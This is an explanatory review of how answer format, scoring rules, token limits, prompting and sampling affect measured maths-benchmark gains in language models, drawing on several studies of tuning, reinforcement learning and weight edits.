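They also marked each reply in two ways. *Strict scoring* gave credit only for a correct answer in the required format, which on GSM8K meant a box on the last line containing a single answer. *Content scoring* also accepted a correct answer outside the box or in a slightly different form. The difference was enormous for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on GSM8K:

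| | Strict scoring | Content scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Requested direct answer | 11.4% | 40.2% |
| Forced direct answer | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Asked for steps | 96.8% | 97.0% |

When the prompt asked for the answer alone, the model usually gave a number about three tokens long and left out the box. It included the box when it wrote out its steps. Asking for steps therefore seems to add 85 points under strict scoring and 57 under content scoring, so 29 points of the apparent benefit come from including the box. Strict scoring would overstate the benefit of an update that made this model show its working in the same way.

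Content scoring doesn't remove every effect of format. Forced answers were 11 points more accurate than requested ones, although almost none of the answers of either kind contained working. For the forced answers, the researchers had written the opening of the box for the model, and this alone seems to have helped it choose the right number.

For most models, the marking rule made little difference on GSM8K. When models were asked for direct answers, the median score was 27.9% under strict scoring and 28.7% under content scoring. On BIG-Bench Hard, however, the median for worked answers was 51.9% under strict scoring and 78.6% under content scoring. Adding five examples with bare answers seemed to raise BIG-Bench Hard accuracy by 21.7 points under strict scoring, but the gain was only 1.4 points under content scoring. The models had mostly learned the required format from the examples.

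A lenient program might give credit for wrong answers, so three of the researchers checked a sample by hand. They marked as correct 98.1% of the answers that only content scoring had accepted. People can also be too lenient. One rater accepted 12 of 27 answers that both programs had marked wrong, while the other two accepted 1 of 49 between them.

### A weight edit that mostly helped a model finish

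Unfinished replies also explain most of a large gain from editing weights. In an experiment by Takehi and colleagues, an AI agent changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, and its MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, rebuilt the edit and measured a rise from 7.6% to 51.7%. They then asked whether the edit had given the model new ability or only let it use ability it already had.

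The unedited model usually failed by repeating itself. On 93% of its attempts at MATH-500 problems, it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. When it finished, it was right 98.6% of the time. Raising the limit to 81,920 tokens raised its score by only 0.2 points, because the model was stuck in a loop. Anything that broke the loops was likely to raise the score, so Yang and colleagues tried changing only how the unedited model generated its replies.

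| | MATH-500 score | Finished replies | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.6% | 7.1% | 30,900 |
| More random sampling | 17.6% | 18.0% | 29,600 |
| Thinking stopped after 8,192 tokens | 33.4% | 34.2% | 10,900 |
| Thinking mode off | 48.6% | 85.9% | 8,300 |
| Edited model | 51.7% | 69.1% | 21,900 |

Switching off thinking mode raised the score by 41.0 points, which is 93% of the 44.1-point gain from the edit. It recovered 82% of the gain on GSM8K and 56% on the maths questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With thinking mode off, the model still wrote out its working, and its replies to MATH-500 problems averaged 8,300 tokens. The audit is therefore about whether a model finishes its working, rather than whether it starts to show any.

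Two versions with similar scores could still differ in which problems they can solve, so Yang and colleagues devised the *beyond-reach test* to check. They took the problems on which the unedited model had looped in all four attempts, including 426 from MATH-500. The unedited model then tried each problem four more times under each of eight settings, including those in the table. A problem counted as within its reach if it solved it at least once in these 32 attempts. Of the edited model's correct answers to the looping problems, 97.7% on MATH-500 and 99.3% on GSM8K were to problems within the unedited model's reach.

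The few answers beyond the unedited model's reach could be evidence of new ability, but 32 attempts may miss problems that it could sometimes solve. Yang and colleagues therefore gave several models 32 attempts each at the problems that had remained out of reach, 101 in each test set. One was a positive control, a copy that they had trained on correct solutions from a model with about 11 times as many weights.

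| Problems solved at least once | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, same eight settings again | 24 | 28 |
| Unedited model, thinking mode off | 55 | 59 |
| Edited model | 36 | 41 |
| Copy trained on a larger model's solutions, three runs | 44–52 | 72–73 |

With thinking mode off, the unedited model solved more of these problems than the edited model. A model that finishes more of its replies has more chances to be right, so the researchers also compared equal numbers of finished replies to each problem. In that comparison, the edited model still solved 21 fewer problems on MATH-500 (95% interval 9 to 33) and 18 fewer on GSM8K (7 to 30).

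The test can't rule out that the edit added some ability. On MATH-500, even the copy trained on a larger model's solutions didn't beat the unedited model with thinking mode off, so the test could miss an addition of that size, though it did detect the training on GSM8K. On the MMLU-Pro maths questions, the edit could have added up to 8 of the 185 questions that were out of reach. The evidence also comes mainly from one edit to one small model, and more attempts would probably bring more problems within reach.

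Solving a problem once in 32 attempts does not show how reliable a model is. When Yang and colleagues counted every unfinished reply as wrong, a single reply from the edited model was right more often than one from the unedited model under its best setting, by 3.1 points on MATH-500 and 9.3 on GSM8K. But the edited model used far more tokens than the unedited model did with thinking mode off. Taking the unedited model's most common answer from up to four shorter replies, with thinking mode off and within the same token budget, gave 56.1% on MATH-500 and roughly matched the edited model on GSM8K. The 3.1-point lead is also smaller than the 3.6-point gap between the two teams' measurements of the same edited model.

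### What an evaluation should report

Readers can separate a gain in mathematical ability from a change in format only if the evaluation reports:

- the full prompt for each model, including any template and solved examples, and how the original model scores with other reasonable prompts
- the token limit and stopping rule, the share of replies that hit the limit, and the accuracy of those that finished
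- the rule for extracting answers, the share of replies with no readable answer, and the score under both strict and lenient marking
- the share of worked answers before and after the update, or *w* with its length limit
- the original model's score when only the prompt or decoding changes, and, for a weight edit, the score after a random update of the same size
- how much the score varies when nothing changes. Ariel and colleagues regenerated 50 long replies from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B with the same settings, and 9 of them got a different mark.

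## Do arithmetic and maths scores rise with the share of worked answers?

Maths scores usually rise when a model shows its working more often, because most models get more problems right with written steps than without. How much they rise depends on how well the model does without written steps. For a typical open instruct model, showing the working on ten more problems in every hundred adds about six correct answers on GSM8K. For one of the strongest models, it adds fewer than one. Tuning can also raise a score without changing the answer format, and researchers disagree about how much of that gain is new ability.

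### Splitting a gain into format and accuracy

The formula for a model's score, *s* × (accuracy of worked answers) + (1 − *s*) × (accuracy of direct answers), can also divide a gain between format and accuracy. In an invented case, an update raises *s*, the share of worked answers, from 0.2 to 0.9. It also raises the accuracy of worked answers from 0.60 to 0.62, while direct answers stay at 0.20. The two scores are

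before: 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.28

after: 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.578

The change in format accounts for 0.7 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.28 of the rise, and better working for 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. If the calculation instead improves the working first, format accounts for 0.294 and better working for 0.004. In either order, format explains about 94% or more of the gain.

The same calculation works for any two answer formats. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) describes an earlier reinforcement learning study that attributed most of a Qwen2.5 base model's gain to a shift from writing solutions in code to writing them in ordinary language.

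The split can go badly wrong when a model chooses which problems to work through. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and a model has these accuracies before and after an update:

| | Direct answer | Worked answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 80% | 90% |
| Hard problems | 10% | 50% |

Before the update, the model shows its working only on the hard problems. Its direct answers are 80% accurate, its worked answers are 50% accurate, and it scores 65% overall. After the update, it shows its working on every problem and scores 70%. The entire 5-point gain came from showing its working on the easy problems, and the model is no better at either kind of answer than it was. Yet the formula attributes a 15-point loss to the change in format and a 20-point gain to better working.

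Real models choose in this way too, though less sharply. Ariel and colleagues measured each question's difficulty by how often other models got it wrong when forced to answer directly. The odds of a long answer rose by a factor of 1.11 for every 10 percentage points of difficulty, on both GSM8K and MATH-500. At that rate, the odds would nearly double between a question that 20% of models got wrong and one that 80% got wrong.

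Testing the model on every question in both formats, once forced to answer directly and once asked for steps, solves this problem. In the example, the model would score 45% with direct answers and 70% with steps, both before and after the update, so the gain must have come from its choice of format.

### Changing the prompt and keeping the weights

In 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues reviewed, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answers. In their own experiment, they tested forced direct answers as well as requested ones, so they could compare three scores on the same questions.

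Models sometimes wrote long answers to MATH-500 questions despite being asked for the answer alone, and these long answers were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the models were right 17.7% of the time when forced to answer directly and 46.9% when asked for steps. Unrequested working therefore gave about 70% of the accuracy gain that came from asking for it. Short answers were no more accurate than forced answers to the same questions (24.3% compared with 27.9%).

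Long answers may have scored lower than answers with requested steps because some of them contained no working. A judge found a step in 68% of them. If those scored like answers with requested steps and the rest scored like forced answers, the average would be 0.68 × 46.9 + 0.32 × 17.7 = 37.6%, very close to the measured 38.0%. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the answers with a step in the judge's sample were 7.5 points less accurate than answers with requested steps. Long answers closed 70% of the gap between forced answers and answers with requested steps, but this figure pools answers across models, so models that often write long answers contribute most to it. In the median model, long answers closed only 47% of the gap.

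The best evidence that working causes the higher scores comes from rewording the sentence that asks for the final answer. In every model whose long-answer share, *w*, varied by at least 0.2 across the four wordings, accuracy rose with *w*, while forced answers stayed about equally accurate. The weights and questions were the same, so neither better training nor easier questions can explain the rise. In a second count, which selected models slightly differently, there was one exception among 32 cases.

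Length matters less than whether an answer includes a step. Ariel and colleagues compared each model's score when asked to answer directly with its score when forced to. On GSM8K, the share of answers judged to contain a step explained 66% of the variation in this difference across models, and *w* explained 41%.

### Predicting the gain from *w*

Ariel and colleagues turned these findings into a formula. Let *C* be a model's accuracy when asked for steps and *F* its accuracy when forced to answer directly. If long answers to a request for the answer alone score like *C*, and short ones like *F*, then

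requested accuracy = *w* × *C* + (1 − *w*) × *F*

Subtracting this from *C* gives the benefit of asking for steps that an evaluator will measure against requested direct answers:

measured gain = (1 − *w*)(*C* − *F*)

The formula was tested on Qwen4-Max, a strong commercial model, using all 398 numeric MATH-500 problems. The model's share of worked answers, *w*, was 0.79, and asking for steps raised its score by 16.0 points over forced direct answers. The formula therefore predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points over requested direct answers. The measured gain was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.9. An evaluator who only requested direct answers would have concluded that Qwen4-Max hardly needs to show its working, even though it was already doing so on most problems.

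The formula predicted the ranking of models by measured gain well on MATH-500, where it put 24 of 406 pairs in the wrong order, and less well on GSM8K, where it got 48 wrong. On BIG-Bench Hard, it helped only when the marking program accepted answers in the wrong format. It failed on HotpotQA, where long answers are often just long names.

By the same reasoning, if an update changes only the format, raising *s* and leaving *C* and *F* alone, the score should rise by roughly the change in *s* times (*C* − *F*). For the median model in the main group of 29, *C* − *F* was 59 points on GSM8K and 44 on MATH-500, so raising *s* by 0.1 should add about 6 and 4 points. Qwen4-Max got 90% of a sample of GSM8K problems right without any steps, so its *C* − *F* on GSM8K was only 6 points. Raising its *s* by 0.1 would add 0.6 points on GSM8K and 1.6 on MATH-500. As models get better at answering grade-school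 problems directly, a change in format can explain less of a gain on GSM8K.

Showing steps can also lower a model's score, as it did for the small models that Wei and colleagues tested, but this now seems uncommon. Ariel and colleagues examined eight series of models, where the models within each series differ only in size. On each test set, asking for steps lowered the smallest model's score in at most three of the eight series.

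### Base models that beat their tuned versions

Munjal and colleagues report many cases in which instruction-tuned models scored lower than their base models. They compared eight base models, from 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters, with their tuned versions by pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is right. Tuned models should score higher if tuning makes them show their working and working raises scores.

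The table gives pass@20 for five of the pairs, with the base version first. In the first GSM8K column, the prompts ask for steps but contain no solved examples.

| | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5%, 84.8% | 83.3%, 85.8% | 75.0%, 78.0% |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7%, 61.9% | 73.9%, 81.3% | 29.0%, 67.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7%, 67.0% | 96.2%, 97.4% | 88.8%, 78.0% |
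| Llama 3 70B | 90.8%, 58.2% | 95.4%, 91.5% | 52.6%, 59.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9%, 67.6% | 97.9%, 95.8% | 93.8%, 94.2% |

Without examples, the base version of Llama 3 70B scored 32.67 points higher than the tuned version. Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuned models, unlike base models, depend on examples to bring out their reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that the base and tuned models were sampled differently. For base models, the researchers used Wang and Zhou's branching method, which starts each of the 20 replies with a different first token. For tuned models, they drew 20 random samples at a temperature of 0.05, which is so low that the model nearly always picks its most probable token. The tuned model's replies would therefore have been almost identical, so the comparison is closer to 20 attempts by the base model against one by the tuned model.

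The output formats also differed. Tuned models had to put their steps and a short answer into JSON, a data format with strict rules about brackets and quotation marks. Base models could write freely, and a small language model then extracted the first answer from their text.

These differences probably account for most of the deficit on GSM8K. When Ariel and colleagues asked the tuned Qwen3-14B for steps, it solved 94.8% of the problems in a single attempt, so it should solve more than 67.0% in twenty. The ranking of the tuned models is also odd, since the one with 0.6 billion parameters beat Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion, by 17 points. The larger models must have lost many correct answers because of something in the prompt or the extraction, and eight examples were enough to fix it. Munjal and colleagues don't report how many replies were unreadable, which would have shown whether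 this explanation is right.

On MATH-500, the tuned version of Llama 3 3B gained 38 points under one marking program and 31 under another, even though the conditions favoured its base model. SmolLM-3B gained 14 and 12 points. A change in format is unlikely to explain all of these gains, because branching usually finds some worked answers in a base model. For larger models, the differences were mostly smaller and depended on the marking program. JSON may have caused some of the errors here too, because it treats the backslash as a special character and the usual notation for a fraction begins with one.

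Munjal and colleagues also used MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations such as risk scores and dosages. Asking for steps raised the tuned Kimi-K2's score from 38% to 70% and the tuned Llama 3 70B's from 22% to 45%. It made almost no difference to the tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which may have been writing steps in both conditions. The base models' scores are identical to two decimal places in both conditions, so the researchers probably used one set of replies for both. The results therefore can't show whether base models benefit less from the request.

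### Which errors more training removes

An older error analysis comes closer to separating format from skill. It was designed to test the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that later tuning mainly teaches it a style. The hypothesis comes from the paper that introduced LIMA, the small set of general requests and responses.

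Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned Llama 3 base models on 100, 1,000 or all 7,500 or so of the GSM8K training problems. The solutions broke each problem into smaller questions, answered them in turn, and ended with GSM8K's usual marker and the answer. GPT-4o then examined every wrong reply on the test set for three kinds of error, any of which could appear together:

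- **formatting**, such as a missing explanation or a missing marker before the answer
- **reasoning**, such as misunderstanding the question
- **arithmetic**

Formatting errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with 1,000 examples and fell further with the full set.

The scores followed a power law, which for the 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K was

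score = 19.47 × (number of examples)^(1/7.66)

This gives about 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with 7,500. A bare number would have counted as a formatting error, so the model had probably stopped giving many bare numbers by 100 examples. A rise in *s* would then explain little of the 26-point gain between 100 and 7,500 examples. However, GPT-4o read only the wrong replies, so the counts would have missed any correct bare numbers.

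Raghavendra and colleagues also found that the total number of mistakes correlated more closely with reasoning errors than with formatting errors (*r*² of 0.98 versus 0.93). That difference is too small to mean much, particularly if it rests on only the four model versions in the error analysis, and it is much weaker evidence than the levelling off.

Another of their comparisons shows that style alone can do little for maths scores. They tuned Llama 3 8B on either 1,000 LIMA examples or 1,000 GSM8K examples. The LIMA model scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the GSM8K model scored 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their responses to the GSM8K questions, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K model's 0.24% of the time. Some of the gap in scores may come from how answers were extracted, since only the GSM8K model had learned to end with the benchmark's answer marker. Even so, a judge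 that prefers more polished answers is clearly a poor guide to mathematical accuracy.

The extra examples might have made the model more reliable at methods it already knew, as Raghavendra and colleagues mention, so these results don't show that the examples taught it new mathematics.

### How much information a good score needs

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replied to this criticism by making the hypothesis more precise. They ask how long a program must be to reach a given score if it can use the base model's weights without counting them towards its length. The program might contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples, or a small set of weight changes. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires must already be in the base model.

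Three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K with a minimal prompt. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, a gain of at least 42 points. The shortest useful programs generally add a compressed prompt with a few solved examples. With a budget of about 150 kilobytes, the best score was 78.4%, about 6 points higher, and much longer programs barely improved on that.

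A few hundred bytes can show a model how to set out an answer but can't contain much mathematics, so most of the first gain must have come from ability the model already had. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't measure *s*, and some of the gain may come from the model stopping in the right place or writing its answer where the marking script expects it. Their program lengths are upper limits, since a shorter program might exist.

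Their other result supports the critics. The best score they could get from the SmolLM3 base model was 58.4%, even with programs of several gigabytes, compared with 82.8% after the developers' full post-training. The 24-point difference could be new ability, though the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems. The two papers' findings conflict less than they seem to, because a small amount of information brings a base model most of the way to a good score, while the remaining gains can require far more.

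### Released ability and added ability

Researchers who think tuning mainly releases ability point to what base models can do with many attempts. If a model solves *c* out of *n* sampled attempts at a problem, the standard estimate of pass@*k* for that problem, given in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026), is

pass@*k* = 1 − (ways to choose *k* of the *n* − *c* wrong attempts) / (ways to choose *k* of all *n* attempts)

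With one correct attempt in ten, pass@1 is 0.1 and pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5.

Pass@k suits questions about format because it counts correct worked answers even if the model rarely writes them. Suppose a base model shows its working in 10% of its attempts at a problem, gets 60% of those right, and always fails when it answers directly. Its chance of at least one correct answer is 6% in one attempt (pass@1) and 71% in twenty (pass@20). If tuning raised the share of worked answers, *s*, to 1 and changed nothing else, pass@1 would rise from 6% to 60%, while pass@20 would rise only from 71% to almost 100%. With a few hundred attempts, the two versions would score almost the same.

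*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports nearly the same pattern on MATH-500, after reinforcement learning rather than instruction tuning. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 60.6% to 74.2%, while its pass@256 fell from 97.2% to 97.0%. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 63.6% and pass@256 stayed at 95.8%. Reinforcement learning made these models more reliable without noticeably widening the set of problems they could solve.

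*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* finds that base models solve more problems than their trained versions when *k*, the number of attempts at each problem, is large. On Minerva, a set of harder science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's replies, which suggests that it could have written them. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

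The opposing evidence comes from other models and training methods:

- *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, starting from one that already imitated DeepSeek R1. On programming problems, the trained model stayed about 10% ahead at every *k* up to 1,024.
- *INFUSER* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base, which then stayed ahead of the original on MATH-500 and three competition sets for every *k* up to 128. On a test of general reasoning, however, the original caught up at *k* = 4.
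- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a base model. After supervised tuning, it mainly made the model's existing solutions more likely.
- *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) checked a range of models after reinforcement learning and found that gains in pass@1 generally came with gains in pass@5 and pass@10.

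Part of the conflict comes from the choice of *k*, the number of attempts. A trained model can lead at 10 attempts and trail at 500, so a study that stops at 10 will miss the reversal. That can't explain the programming result, which persisted through 1,024 attempts.

Instruction tuning is closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning, and the evidence on imitation is mixed. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions had a pass@*k* well above its base model's at every *k*. The researchers conclude that a model can learn new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger one. But supervised tuning can also make a model's solutions less varied. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem from Gemma-2-2B. The longer the model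 had trained, the more its solutions repeated the same answer and sequence of calculations, which lowers pass@*k*. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found that standard supervised tuning consistently made outputs less varied.

This loss depends partly on how the training weights each token. *PriFT* (2026) tested alternatives to ordinary supervised tuning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Compared with ordinary tuning, one method raised average accuracy by 12 points but lowered pass@16 by almost 2. Another raised average accuracy by 17 points and pass@16 by 14.

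Other research suggests that trained models improve by learning where to reconsider a step, not merely by writing more of the words associated with reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared a trained model with its base and found that replacing a few of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices improved accuracy. Adding "Wait" to the base model's replies by fixed rules made the word much more common but did not reproduce the benefit. The base model could still have some of this skill and need the right cue to use it, so the result is compatible with both positions.

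### What pass@*k* can miss

A model given many attempts at a problem may solve it by guessing. The answers to AIME, a difficult American competition, are whole numbers below 1,000, so random guessing would solve 12% of the problems within 128 attempts and 64% within 1,024. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that the lead from reinforcement learning on AIME 2025 shrank from 8.3% with 8 attempts to 1.2% with 128, which it attributes to the small range of possible answers. On a set of programming problems, where guessing rarely works, the lead was still 5% with 128 attempts.

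Guessing matters even more when the question is about format, because a lucky guess with no working scores the same as a complete solution. The best check is to read the solutions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* did this for the GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. For the trained model, the count was 23 out of 25. So on grade-school problems, the base model's rare successes were mostly worked solutions.

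*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that pass@*k* approaches 100% for any problem that a model has some chance of solving, so a good model and a poor one look the same at very large *k*. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* therefore recommends values between about 2 and 32. But low values can miss real ability, since a model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has only a 28% chance of solving it within 32 attempts. No single *k* therefore separates ability that tuning brought out from ability that it added.

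The models' training data may also have included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which contain no information about whether an answer is right. Its MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that the random rewards amplified the Qwen model's existing habit of reasoning in code. Another is that the model had memorised test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for 3.8%. A high pass@256 for a Qwen base model on MATH-500 may therefore partly reflect memorised problems and overstate the model's ability.

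### An experiment that would decide a case

A researcher can find out what an update did by testing the model before and after it in three conditions: forced direct answers, an open prompt that doesn't mention working, and a prompt that asks for steps. In an invented example, three different updates each double the score on the open prompt from 28% to 56%.

| | Forced direct | Open prompt | Steps requested | *s* on the open prompt |
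|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 20% | 28% | 60% | 0.2 |
| Update that changes only the format | 20% | 56% | 60% | 0.9 |
| Update that changes only accuracy | 48% | 56% | 88% | 0.2 |
| Update that changes both | 26% | 56% | 76% | 0.6 |

With all three conditions, the researcher can tell these updates apart by splitting the change in the open score:

format: (change in *s*) × (*C* − *F* before the update)

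accuracy: (*s* after the update) × (change in *C*) + (1 − *s* after the update) × (change in *F*)

For the update that changes both format and accuracy, format contributes 0.4 × 40 = 16 points and accuracy contributes 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 6 = 12 points. The formula assumes that the model doesn't choose its format by difficulty. If it does, the two parts won't add up to the measured change, and the researcher should calculate them separately for easy and hard problems.

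Researchers should check that each condition worked. A base model may ignore a request for steps, so a judge has to confirm that *s* is near 1 when steps are requested. If it isn't, researchers can add the same worked examples to both versions' prompts. The forced condition needs an opening that both versions can continue with a number. The token limit must leave room for complete solutions, and the marking program should accept correct answers in any reasonable form.

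The number of problems limits how small an effect the experiment can detect. If the update changes the mark on 15% of the problems in the requested condition, whether from right to wrong or wrong to right, the 95% interval for the change in score would be about ±2 points on GSM8K's 1,319 problems, ±3.4 on MATH-500 and ±5.4 on a sample of 200. Skianis and Likas ran the open and requested conditions before and after each edit to a model's weights, but with 200 problems and no forced condition. Ariel and colleagues ran all three conditions on thousands of problems, but not before and after an update.

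If the score rises when both versions show their working, format can't be the reason, but the update may still have helped the model use ability it already had rather than added new ability. Repeated sampling with steps requested can help distinguish the two. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) describes sampling each version 256 times per problem and sorting the problems into those solved by both versions, only the original, only the updated one, or neither. A large number of problems solved only by the updated version would suggest added ability, especially if the answers are hard to guess and the solutions are valid.

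Some problems will land in that group by chance. If the original model solves a problem on 0.3% of its attempts, it has a 46% chance of failing all 256. The researcher should run the original model a second time and count the problems it solves only in the second run. Only a higher count after the update is evidence that the update added something.
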